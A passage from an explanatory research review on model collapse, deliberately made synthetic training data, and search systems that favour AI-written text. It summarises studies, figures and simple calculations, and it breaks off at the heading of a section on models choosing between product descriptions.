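| Accuracy on new combinations of familiar sentence parts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Mistral's results were nearly the same. Without a filter, they rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and then fell to 0.34, while with the quality filter they ended at 0.47. Using a judge from a different model family also made almost no difference.

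Guo and colleagues argue that iterated learning predicts the rise and fall when nothing rewards communication, because learning first makes the language more systematic and then removes distinctions. They think ordinary model collapse should produce only a decline. But they generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded unlikely words, which could also have tidied up messy sentences for a few generations before the loss of variety dominated.

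To rule out tidying, the researchers ran another chain that started with perfectly regular text from an artificial grammar. Compositionality rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The rise of 0.02 is too small to rule out tidying, because the five unfiltered runs that started from natural text differed by up to 0.04 at generation 10, ranging from 0.29 to 0.33. The later decline and the quality filter's advantage over the random one are much clearer.

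### Which constructions and verbs survived

The chain with no filter lost rare constructions first. Guo and colleagues tracked 50 kinds of construction and measured their variety with entropy, which is highest when a text uses many kinds about equally often. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The software used to identify constructions was somewhat worse at recognising rare ones, but not by enough to explain this gap.

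The early losses included patterns such as "the more you read, the more you know", rhetorical questions, and sentences that emphasize one part, such as "It was Anna who called". Plain statements such as "Anna called the office" lasted to the end. On average, grammatical constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose lasted until about the fourth generation, while basic sentence patterns lasted until almost the ninth.

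The paper suggests that models lose constructions that serve a purpose in conversation sooner than ones that are just a matter of grammar. But the conversational constructions are also rarer, which could explain the difference, since how common a construction was correlated strongly with how long it survived (0.73, where 1 would be perfect). Testing this would require comparing constructions that are equally common but serve different purposes.

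Verbs became more regular, as the "strived" example would suggest. The share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation. By the tenth, the models sometimes wrote "goed". This is surprising because every generation started from a pretrained model whose training data must have included "went" very often. On the web, editors and spellcheckers would probably catch "goed", though they might let "strived" through.

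Lower temperatures made these changes faster and more extreme. At a temperature of 0.5, compositionality peaked in the second generation and ended at 0.24, while at 1.0 it peaked in the fourth and ended at 0.37. Giving each generation only 5,000 passages also made compositionality peak earlier, as the theory of iterated learning predicts, because learners with less evidence rely more on their priors.

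### Does the word count show a lost tail?

Guo and colleagues also interpret a change in word frequencies as a loss of the tail. In most texts, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to

1 / *r*^α,

where *r* is the word's rank from most to least common. The Zipf exponent, α, is close to 1 in natural language. In Llama's output, it fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

On its own, a falling exponent suggests the opposite, because it makes the curve flatter. With an exponent of 1.07, the thousandth most common word appears about once for every 1,600 uses of the most common one, compared with about once for every 290 at 0.82. Less common words that are still in use have therefore become more frequent relative to the most common one.

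The number of different words is a better sign of a lost tail. It fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209, in a collection with the same number of passages. With the quality filter, 22,847 remained. The models seem to have used fewer different words but used them more evenly, which an exponent alone can't show.

### How far the ten-generation result reaches

Five runs are few for precise estimates, and according to the paper, its "95%" confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. The largest differences are far too big for this to matter. A more serious limit is that both models date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters. Larger models may retain rare constructions better.

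Every generation also began with the same pretrained model. This matches the theory, in which all learners share one prior, and it ensures that changes between generations come from the text rather than from repeated training of the same weights. But developers train new models on new corpora and often change the design, so in practice the prior changes from one generation to the next. The shared starting point also meant that every generation began with what the pretrained model had learned from human writing, which may have slowed the damage.

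No new human text entered the chain, so its conditions were much harsher than the web's. The quality filter was a one-way check by a model rather than a conversation. It may have preserved compositionality because it rewarded clear communication, or because the model favored text that resembled ordinary human prose. The filter would help a developer in either case, but it would confirm the theory only if it worked by rewarding clear communication.

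### When one of the learners is a person

A language that passes between models may adapt to them, unless people also use it and it has to work for both. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, tested this with a guessing game. Players first learned random labels such as "watopo" for 15 pictures, which differed in the shape, colour and number of objects. Then one player sent a label, and the other tried to choose the right picture from four. Finally, each player labelled all 27 possible pictures, including 12 they hadn't seen.

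The researchers compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of a person and Llama 3 70B, and 15 simulations from their earlier work with two copies of the model. Before the game began, people could reproduce only 10% of the labels correctly. The model reproduced 45%, partly because the full list of labels was in its prompt.

Human pairs improved from 52% correct guesses in the first round to 80% in the fourth, and their final languages gave different pictures different labels 84% of the time. In the model pairs, only 62% of labels were unique. The models' labels were also longer, with their parts in a more rigid order. The models reused one label for several pictures but could still often guess correctly, because the other choices on the screen made the meaning clear.

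In theory, communication should prevent this kind of ambiguity, yet it appeared in a communication game. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the instruction to communicate well may have been too weak, or that the wrong answers were too easy to rule out. Whether a test keeps a language expressive therefore depends on how demanding the test is. A quality filter that uses only easy questions could likewise let through a chatbot's vague answer.

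Mixed pairs ended up with languages more like those of people. Their labels were shorter and more varied than those of model pairs, and they more often gave different pictures different labels. But their languages were less systematic, and the players guessed correctly only 66% of the time in the last round. The researchers told all 15 people that they were playing with another person, and nine believed it.

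Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that models are more flexible partners than people, and that contact with people helps keep a shared vocabulary human-like. The game's design may partly explain this. The model's weights never changed, and every label the person sent went straight into its list of examples, so it would pick up human labels easily. In everyday life, people may adapt to models too, and an experiment lasting about 70 minutes is little evidence of how people write after years of using chatbots.

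### How human text dilutes the pull

Neither the closed chains nor the guessing game measures how strong this pull is on the web, where every corpus mixes human and AI-written text. The following calculation is an illustration made for this report and does not come from the studies.

Suppose a model learns its corpus perfectly but shifts a share *e* of its output towards a distribution it prefers. A share *m* of the next corpus comes from this model, and the rest comes from people whose writing doesn't change. If the preferred distribution has weight *w* in one model's output, its weight in the next model's output is

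*e* + (1 − *e*)*mw*.

The first term is the new shift, and the second is what remains of earlier shifts. After many rounds, the weight settles at

*e* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*m*).

| Share of training text from the last model (*m*) | Final weight if *e* = 0.05 | Final weight if *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.23 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

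With no human text, even a small preference eventually takes over completely. With half human text, a 5% shift nearly doubles. The row for 0.23 matches the earlier example of a corpus with a 77% fresh share, where filters favoured AI text. In that case, a 5% shift grows only to 6.4%, so most of the bias in a model's writing would come from the model itself rather than from repeated training.

The pull would also build up slowly in a closed chain. With *e* at 0.05 and no human text, it would take 14 rounds for the preferred distribution to make up half of the output. If developers trained a new generation every year, other changes in how they build models would probably matter more over those 14 years.

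If *e* is zero, the preferred distribution never gains any weight, and the model converges to human writing, as in Hardt's result. Any *e* above zero leaves a permanent gap, because the model repeats the shift in every round. In practice, *e* should vary across features of language. A model has plenty of evidence about common grammar, so its shift there may be close to zero. It has much less evidence about a rare idiom or a little-known place, so its expectations could have far more influence there.

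The calculation treats all models as a single model. If models from different companies had different preferences, their shifts would partly cancel out, but models with similar designs and training data may well have similar preferences. If people begin to write more like models, the pull will be stronger than the table shows.

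## What does synthetic text add when developers choose it deliberately?

Developers who make synthetic data can choose its subject and style, check it, and decide how much to mix with natural text collected from the web, books and other ordinary sources. Synthetic data controlled this way usually improves models. The gains are large in mathematics, code and question-answering tests, but much smaller on ordinary prose.

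Developers make synthetic text partly because good web pages are scarce. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of web text, which leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens.

### Four ways to make training text

In rephrasing, a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The developer then adds the rewrite to the corpus, usually alongside natural pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's page for a Porsche cooling part. The page repeated the product's name three times and listed every model year from 1978 to 1989. The encyclopedia version turned this into tidy paragraphs but added its own sales pitch. The question-and-answer version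 included a question about where the bolts would go, a misreading of the page's statement that the part "bolts in stock location".

Some developers train the rewriting model to avoid such mistakes. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards rewrites that use clear language, stay faithful to the source, and cover what the model being trained has not yet learned.

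Textbook-style generation relies less on the source. In Kang and colleagues' version, a model reads a web page, outlines a ten-chapter book, and then writes each chapter from the outline alone, so most of the facts must come from its weights.

In distillation, a smaller model trains on a more capable model's answers. Hugging Face used this method for nearly all of SmolLM3's training after pretraining, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The fourth method is to generate many solutions to a problem, check each one, and keep only those that pass.

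TinyStories and Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic pretraining well known in 2023. Phi-1.5 was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the test scores of much larger models. But *It's All Training* (2026) reports that later Phi models again included selected web pages, and it attributes the lack of variety in the early textbook corpora to reliance on a single template.

### What mixing does to training

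Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the synthetic text for the main comparison. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles, books, court opinions, film subtitles and other collections that predate ChatGPT, so the test text was almost entirely human-written.

Rephrased text alone was no better than natural web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text was much better than either, and in longer runs it reached the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than natural text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was consistently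 about 30%.

The researchers also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. Natural text alone had the highest estimated loss, and the mixture with one-third encyclopedia-style rewrites had the lowest. These estimates warrant caution because they also imply that textbooks alone would eventually beat natural text, although textbooks did much worse in the actual runs.

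These results seem to conflict with the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which even a small synthetic share eventually stops more data from helping, but that theory assumes the real data perfectly represent what the model will be tested on. Kang and colleagues' natural text was unfiltered web text, full of menus and broken formatting, which rewriting can easily improve. They also studied only one round of training, so their results don't show what happens if later models learn from rewrites produced by earlier ones.

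The unfiltered baseline probably also inflates the speed-up. In a comparison described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), rewriting pages that were already good added essentially nothing. Developers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of high-quality web pages, question-and-answer rewrites of those pages, or both. The model's average test score rose from 37.3% to 44.0% with the natural pages, 44.1% with the rewrites and 43.9% with the mixture.

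### Where the gain appears

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted the compute used to produce the rewrites in their comparison. They used educational web pages archived before 2023, to limit the amount of AI-written text, and rewrites of such pages by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They predicted from smaller runs that the best share of rewrites would be 32% at the largest amount of compute they used. They then trained four large models with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the 32% model did best on a broad collection of texts.

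The test measured surprise in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| General English web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Research papers | 0.766 | 0.760 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 |
| Twitter | 2.591 | 2.453 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 |

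Code accounts for a third of the average improvement, while results on Wikipedia and general web pages hardly changed. The educational pages contained little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it, so some of SmolLM2's knowledge probably reached the new model through the rewrites. The improvement on social media is harder to explain, since nobody asked for rewrites in that style. Layout may be part of the reason, since Kang and colleagues found that blank lines, which are common in test texts but rare in some training sets, were among the tokens that raised a model's loss.

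Rewriting can help even when the model that does it has seen no additional text. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues had only 5 billion tokens of natural text, and training a 3-billion-parameter model on it for more than three passes made the model worse. They then trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text and added its rewrites to the training data. At every model size up to 3 billion parameters, the combined data beat the best result from natural text alone. As with English read forwards and backwards, the same information can be easier to learn in one form than in another.

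This may be why the rewriter doesn't have to be very capable. Kang and colleagues got better results with rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that about 1 billion parameters was enough for most kinds of rewriting.

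### How much recent models use

Recent open models have trained on trillions of synthetic tokens, though their developers rarely give an exact share. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes producing more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a corpus of 20 trillion, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all the synthetic tokens went into the corpus, they made up about 40% of it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA made 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to pages of medium-high quality.

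For a larger model with 550 billion parameters, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports only the combined share of natural and synthetic web text, which was about 49% of the data in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. Token counts can also understate the role of synthetic text. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, the developers repeated synthetic text and the best natural pages several times during training and left out large pools of medium-quality pages.

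### Why a check changes the outcome

A model's samples contain nothing about the world that the model hasn't already learned. Checking the samples can add new information, because it compares them with an outside source such as a correct answer, a running program or a person's judgement.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that could often produce a good answer but could not reliably pick it out by probability. The model calculates eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When it gave only its likeliest answer, that answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60% of problems, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19%.

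A checker doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose a fraction *p* of the generated answers is wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of right answers and a share ψ of wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after the check if

(1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ,

which means that *p* must be less than

1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a check, all right and wrong answers stay in the data, so φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. If the checker keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the limit rises to 75%. Feng and colleagues prove that on a simple task with two possible labels and unlimited data, a new model gets every answer right below this limit and every answer wrong above it.

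Real tasks have no such sudden switch, but the limit still predicted the results well. Without a check, a new eigenvalue model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the model that generated them, which was trained on only 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one when the limit reached about 65%. A checker that keeps every right answer could reach that level while letting through about half of the wrong ones.

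A more capable model isn't always better at selecting synthetic training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then kept the summaries that were most predictable to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selection was no better for training than a random one. Llama 2's own selection worked better. This is less surprising given that the summaries covered many articles Llama 2 had never trained on, which supplied new information.

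The best method for selecting Llama 2's summaries was to compare each one with a professional's summary of the same article. Training on the top 12.5% beat training on all of the human-written summaries. But this method needs a human summary of every article, so it saves no human work.

### When the checker is slightly wrong

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when developers repeat the cycle of generating, checking and retraining. They prove that in a straight-line fit with ever more data, the model converges on whatever the checker believes. Apart from random error, its distance from the checker's belief after *k* rounds is at most

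ρ^*k* × the original distance,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A stricter checker gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to the checker's estimate, the model moves to 9, then 10, then 10.5, and approaches 11. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report a complete success, even though further rounds would undo part of the gain.

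Yi and colleagues saw the early gains and the later plateau in a model that draws handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images, while its checker was trained on 60,000. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of how much its images differed from real ones, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. Checkers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and the weakest ones sometimes made the model worse.

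### Essays and advice have no answer key

Mathematics and programming suit this method because answers can be checked largely without relying on a model's judgment. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. Such checks can still miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, or code that passes its tests but is insecure or hard to maintain. When Ren and colleagues gave language models a light-switch puzzle, a planted bias remained despite an outside check for correctness.

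Synthetic factual writing can be partly checked. *It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a corpus for which developers had models write questions and answers based on passages from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A checker can compare each answer with its source, but this won't reveal errors in the source itself.

An essay or a piece of advice often has no correct version to compare it with. Developers can ask people or a model to judge the writing, but repeated selection will then pull the text towards the judge's preferences. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theory in which selection by a fixed score eventually leaves only the kinds of output that score highest. The quality of advice may also depend on what happens to the person who follows it, and a developer building a corpus cannot wait for that outcome.

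### What rewriting removes

Some of the text that rephrasing removes is noise. In one example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rephrasing deleted a chemical's name that web scraping had inserted into the middle of an unrelated sentence. Removing such noise makes text more predictable without reducing what a model can learn from it.

Rephrasing can also remove useful detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rephrased pages as Wikipedia articles, and the rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. The developers capped each rewrite at 1,024 tokens, so the model had to shorten many pages. It is unclear how much of the lost text mattered.

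Synthetic text also has less varied wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found more distinct two-word sequences in natural web pages than in several kinds of rewrite. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* found that as the sample gets larger, vocabulary grows much faster in human text than in synthetic text. The range of meanings was almost as wide in the synthetic text, which scored 0.95 compared with 0.97 for human text, so wording seems to lose more variety than subject matter does.

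Niklaus and colleagues found that this uniformity can make text less useful for training. They asked several models to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. All 1,000 sampled outputs from Qwen 3 had a clear problem and solution, but 115 began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, and its most common opening appeared just three times. Training on SmolLM2's messier text still gave a higher average score across four styles of rewriting, 16.6 compared with 14.5 for Qwen 3's. SmolLM2 had also received special training in rewriting, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

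A corpus built from a small set of sources also loses facts. SYNTH's largest model declined to answer 20% of questions about subjects in its source articles, and 82% of the checkable facts in its answers were correct. On other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of questions and its accuracy fell to 62%. A model with a similar number of active parameters, trained on ordinary web data, declined only 7% of questions on those subjects and was 81% accurate. SYNTH's developers had trained their model to decline when it didn't know the answer, and it often did so successfully. But rewriting can't supply facts that are missing from both the sources and the model rewriting them.

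### Better models or more familiar tests?

Rewrites often look like the tests that developers use. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts of natural text and rewrites in one of four styles. They compared the results with DCLM, the best natural corpus in their study:

| Training text | Average score, rewrites mixed with natural text | Average score, rewrites alone |
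|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| DCLM (natural text only) | – | 13.8 |

A gain on one test can come with a loss on another, which the averages don't show. When SmolLM2 did the rewriting, the table style beat DCLM by 18.7 points on a test of finding answers in a passage. But it scored lower than DCLM, 7.7 compared with 9.3, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that merely matches a test's format. Adding natural text recovered much of the lost everyday understanding.

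The best share of synthetic text also depends on the test. Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues both found that about 30% worked best for predicting a broad range of human-written text. On Niklaus and colleagues' tests, which consist mostly of questions, scores peaked with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Within Roberts and colleagues' study, the best share was also higher on other tests. It approached 77% for question answering and reached 100% for mathematics and code.

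*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes synthetic questions that were even closer to the tests. NVIDIA's developers made them from the training portions of public test collections, leaving out the test questions themselves. Adding them raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the score rose only from 64.8 to 66.6. Better general knowledge would probably have raised the two scores more evenly, so some of the gain on GPQA may reflect practice with similar questions.

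SYNTH's measured benefit can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *It's All Training*, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had extra practice answering questions. But a model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on a 2025 version of SYNTH scored 10.0, well below the 13.8 scored by a model trained on DCLM. The two studies used different natural text, lengths of training and ways of asking questions, so neither result establishes whether SYNTH is better in general.

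Matching a format can be a legitimate way to improve a model, because a model that answers questions better is more useful to its users, whether or not it gets better at predicting novels or forum posts. People ask chatbots questions, but *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, reports that only 2.7% of web text is conversational. Adding more conversational text improved the scores of the study's models, but the benefit soon levelled off.

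### A shorter route to a model-friendly corpus

Developers can make a corpus suit language models better by rewriting text, even if the web doesn't change. *It's All Training* reports early signs that loss can fall further on SYNTH than on natural text, though losses on different corpora are hard to compare. If a third of a corpus is rewrites, its fresh share is at most 67%, lower than the 77% in the earlier example of filters that favour AI text.

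Rewrites contribute less to a feedback loop, in which models learn from earlier models' output, if developers always start from old human-written pages, as Roberts and colleagues did. Most of the facts then still come from people, although a model supplies the wording, and developers can return to the same originals for each new corpus. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's developers used Common Crawl snapshots up to mid-2025, so some of the pages they rewrote were probably AI-written. They did the rewriting with a Qwen3 model, and Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Patterns from earlier models can therefore reach later ones through the rewriter, even when people wrote all the source pages.

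## Do search engines, rankings and AI readers favour AI-written text?

Many search engines, rankings and AI readers favour AI-written text, but not consistently. Search systems trained on examples of relevant passages usually rank AI rewrites above human originals with the same meaning. Language models choosing between two product descriptions usually pick the AI-written one. The preference tends to shrink or disappear when a system judges whether a page answers a question correctly.

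A small preference can have a large effect if it acts on every generation of text, just as a learner's bias can. Suppose 10% of articles use a certain phrase, and search rankings make those articles 1.2 times as likely as others to serve as examples for the next round of writing. The odds of finding the phrase in an article then rise by 20% each round, and after 12 rounds about half of all articles use it, even if nobody likes or notices it.

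Search rankings affect training corpora only indirectly, because crawlers can still collect pages that rank low. But pages that rank high attract more links and imitators, and site owners may stop writing the kinds of pages that nobody finds.

### What publication preserves

Riis studied selection mathematically using n-gram models, which predict the next token from only the last few. In this setup, many such models learn from one shared corpus and add new text to it. Riis calls the corpus shallow if using more preceding tokens than the models use would not improve prediction.

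A model that uses only one previous token as context can't learn the pattern in a text that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, because 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow either token. With two previous tokens, a model can predict the next one perfectly. If the one-token model generates the next corpus, it produces a random sequence of 0s and 1s, which later models can't predict better than chance, however much context they use.

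Some models in the theory also look ahead, comparing whole continuations before publishing one. Riis proves that this makes no difference in the long run if publication is "descriptive", meaning that models publish whatever is already typical, and every stable corpus is then shallow. Publication is "normative" if texts must meet a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. If the standard requires structure that the short-context models can't produce, a stable corpus keeps some of that structure. For example, a valid proof may depend on a step far outside a model's window, so publishing only valid proofs keeps long-range connections in the corpus.

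Riis compared the two rules in a small exact calculation with five possible tokens. In each of 40 generations, models that saw two previous tokens wrote 20% of the new corpus, and models that worked with five-token blocks published the other 80%. Riis measured the divergence between the five-token blocks in the corpus and those the short-context models would produce. The divergence fell almost to zero when the longer-context models republished blocks in their existing proportions, but it settled at 2.57 bits per block, a little over half the maximum of 4.64, when they followed a standard.

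The standard in this calculation was a fixed set of 30 randomly chosen blocks, which the models kept publishing whatever the corpus looked like. This setup partly guaranteed that structure would persist. Because the blocks were chosen at random, "deeper" text isn't necessarily better. A rule that rewarded an elaborate clickbait formula could also preserve long-range structure.

Later models learn the effects of this selection from their training data, without doing any selecting themselves. Riis proves that a model trained on the published texts learns the next-token probabilities of those texts, or the closest match it can represent.

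The inheritance result applies to any model trained this way, although later preference training can change what a chatbot writes. The results on shallow text are harder to extend. An n-gram model treats each sequence of words as unrelated to the others so, unlike a modern language model, it learns nothing about "the dog slept" from "the cat slept". Riis doesn't claim that large models follow the same dynamics. The theory leaves out social media platforms that amplify some posts over others, and it can't show which standards are applied on the web in practice.

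### Search systems that rank AI text higher

A neural retriever turns a query and a passage into lists of numbers and scores the passage by how well the two lists match. Several studies have found that neural retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a preference researchers call source bias. Older systems that match words show no such consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

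Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections that contained both human passages and AI rewrites, and scored the top five results from −1 (all AI) to +1 (all human).

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a query. These five favoured AI text on all 14 collections, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14.

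When Huang and colleagues trained SimCSE on relevance labels from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, its preference reversed. It then favoured AI text on 13 collections and neither kind on the remaining one. A second retriever, Contriever, also shifted towards AI text on most collections, but its existing preference for AI text weakened on three.

Length doesn't explain the pattern. The AI passages were often shorter than the human ones, but the label-trained retrievers still favoured the AI passages after the researchers lengthened them.

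### Is low perplexity the reason?

AI text usually has lower perplexity than human text, so retrievers might score it higher because it is more predictable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested this by having a Llama model rewrite passages at different temperatures. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the ANCE retriever scored them higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three collections.

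Across individual passages, the link is very weak. Huang and colleagues compared perplexity with retrieval scores for about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages and found correlations between −0.02 and −0.03, which means perplexity accounts for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores. The two results are compatible because averaging over many passages hides the differences between them, so even a tiny effect can look strong if it is consistent. A tiny effect could also decide which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher.

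Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much perplexity changes the score. Their method in effect divides the gap in scores between AI and human passages by the gap in perplexity. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and they describe the effect as relatively weak. The method may still overstate the effect, because it assumes that AI authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers respond to any other difference between AI and human text, the estimate wrongly includes that response as an effect of perplexity.

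Huang and colleagues offer a broader explanation. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate these traits with relevance will therefore tend to favour AI text, even if its training data contained none.

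To test this, they changed the examples of irrelevant passages used in training. The average preference for AI text was 0.097 with the standard mixture of examples, but only 0.023 when the irrelevant passages were ones relevant to other queries, and so similar in style to the relevant ones. The less biased retrievers were also worse at finding relevant passages, which gives search companies a reason not to train them this way.

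A correction after training also helped. The researchers calculated the average difference between the number lists for AI and human passages, then removed that component from every passage's list. Depending on the retriever, this eliminated between a third and nine-tenths of the average preference for AI text across five collections. Using neural networks for search therefore does not make source bias unavoidable.

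### When AI pages fill the results

AI pages on the web are rarely rewrites of a single human page. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) imitated a content farm, a business that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google and had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, combine them into 20 new articles, using distinctive keywords from the originals. They added the articles one at a time and recorded which pages reached the top ten.

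| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, word-matching ranker | AI share of top ten, language-model ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

By the end, an AI article was about twice as likely as an original page to reach the top ten. The BM25 ranker only compares words, so fluent style can't have affected its rankings. The keywords probably explain much of the AI articles' advantage.

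The accuracy of answers based on the top ten stayed at 68% with the word-matching ranker and rose from 68% to 70% with the language-model ranker. Yu and colleagues warn that steady accuracy can hide a loss of independent sources. But some of the AI articles' advantage was deserved, since another model rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages.

In a second experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote engaging articles without using the original pages, then replaced facts in the articles with plausible errors. When these misleading pages made up two-thirds of all pages, they filled 19% of top-ten places with the word-matching ranker and less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. Both rankers therefore demoted them, though the errors may not be the only reason, because the pages also lacked the originals' material and keywords.

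### Models that retrieve their own answers

Chatbots with a search tool read web pages before answering, and people may publish those answers as new pages. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* without retraining any model. They work at Graphite, the marketing agency that counted AI-written articles. Graphite sells search services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

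Each simulation began with a question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for it. A model answered the question ten times. The researchers had it expand one or more of these answers into articles, then either added the articles to the sources or replaced original pages with them. They repeated this process for up to 30 rounds. They counted a simulation as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things or, for questions asking for advice, if every pair of answers they compared said essentially the same thing.

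Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists, but after five rounds every list named the same people. Repeating the simulation produced a different set of names each time, so the final answer depended partly on chance.

A single new article was often enough to start the collapse. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own account of the study, reports that about 3% of questions comparing products, people or places had collapsed before any new article appeared. The share rose to 23% after one article replaced an original page, and to only 29% when all the pages were replaced at once.

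Graphite found that models cited 39% of the articles based on their own answers, but only 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. After it adjusted for eight quality scores, being based on the model's own answer raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship alone made no difference. The company can't tell whether the models responded to the articles' style or to their agreement with the answers the models would have given anyway. The articles also combined material from the other sources, so citing one was a little like citing a summary.

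The simulations left out new human writing. About a third of them guaranteed that the model would see the new articles. In the rest, the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, and roughly three-quarters of those still collapsed. Longer first answers that mentioned more names were more resistant to collapse.

Graphite also estimated that 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 contained substantial AI text, up from 39% in January. These figures alone don't show that ChatGPT favours AI text, because about half of new articles are AI-written by Graphite's earlier count, and the AI share of all the pages it could have cited for these questions is unknown.

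### Models choosing between descriptions

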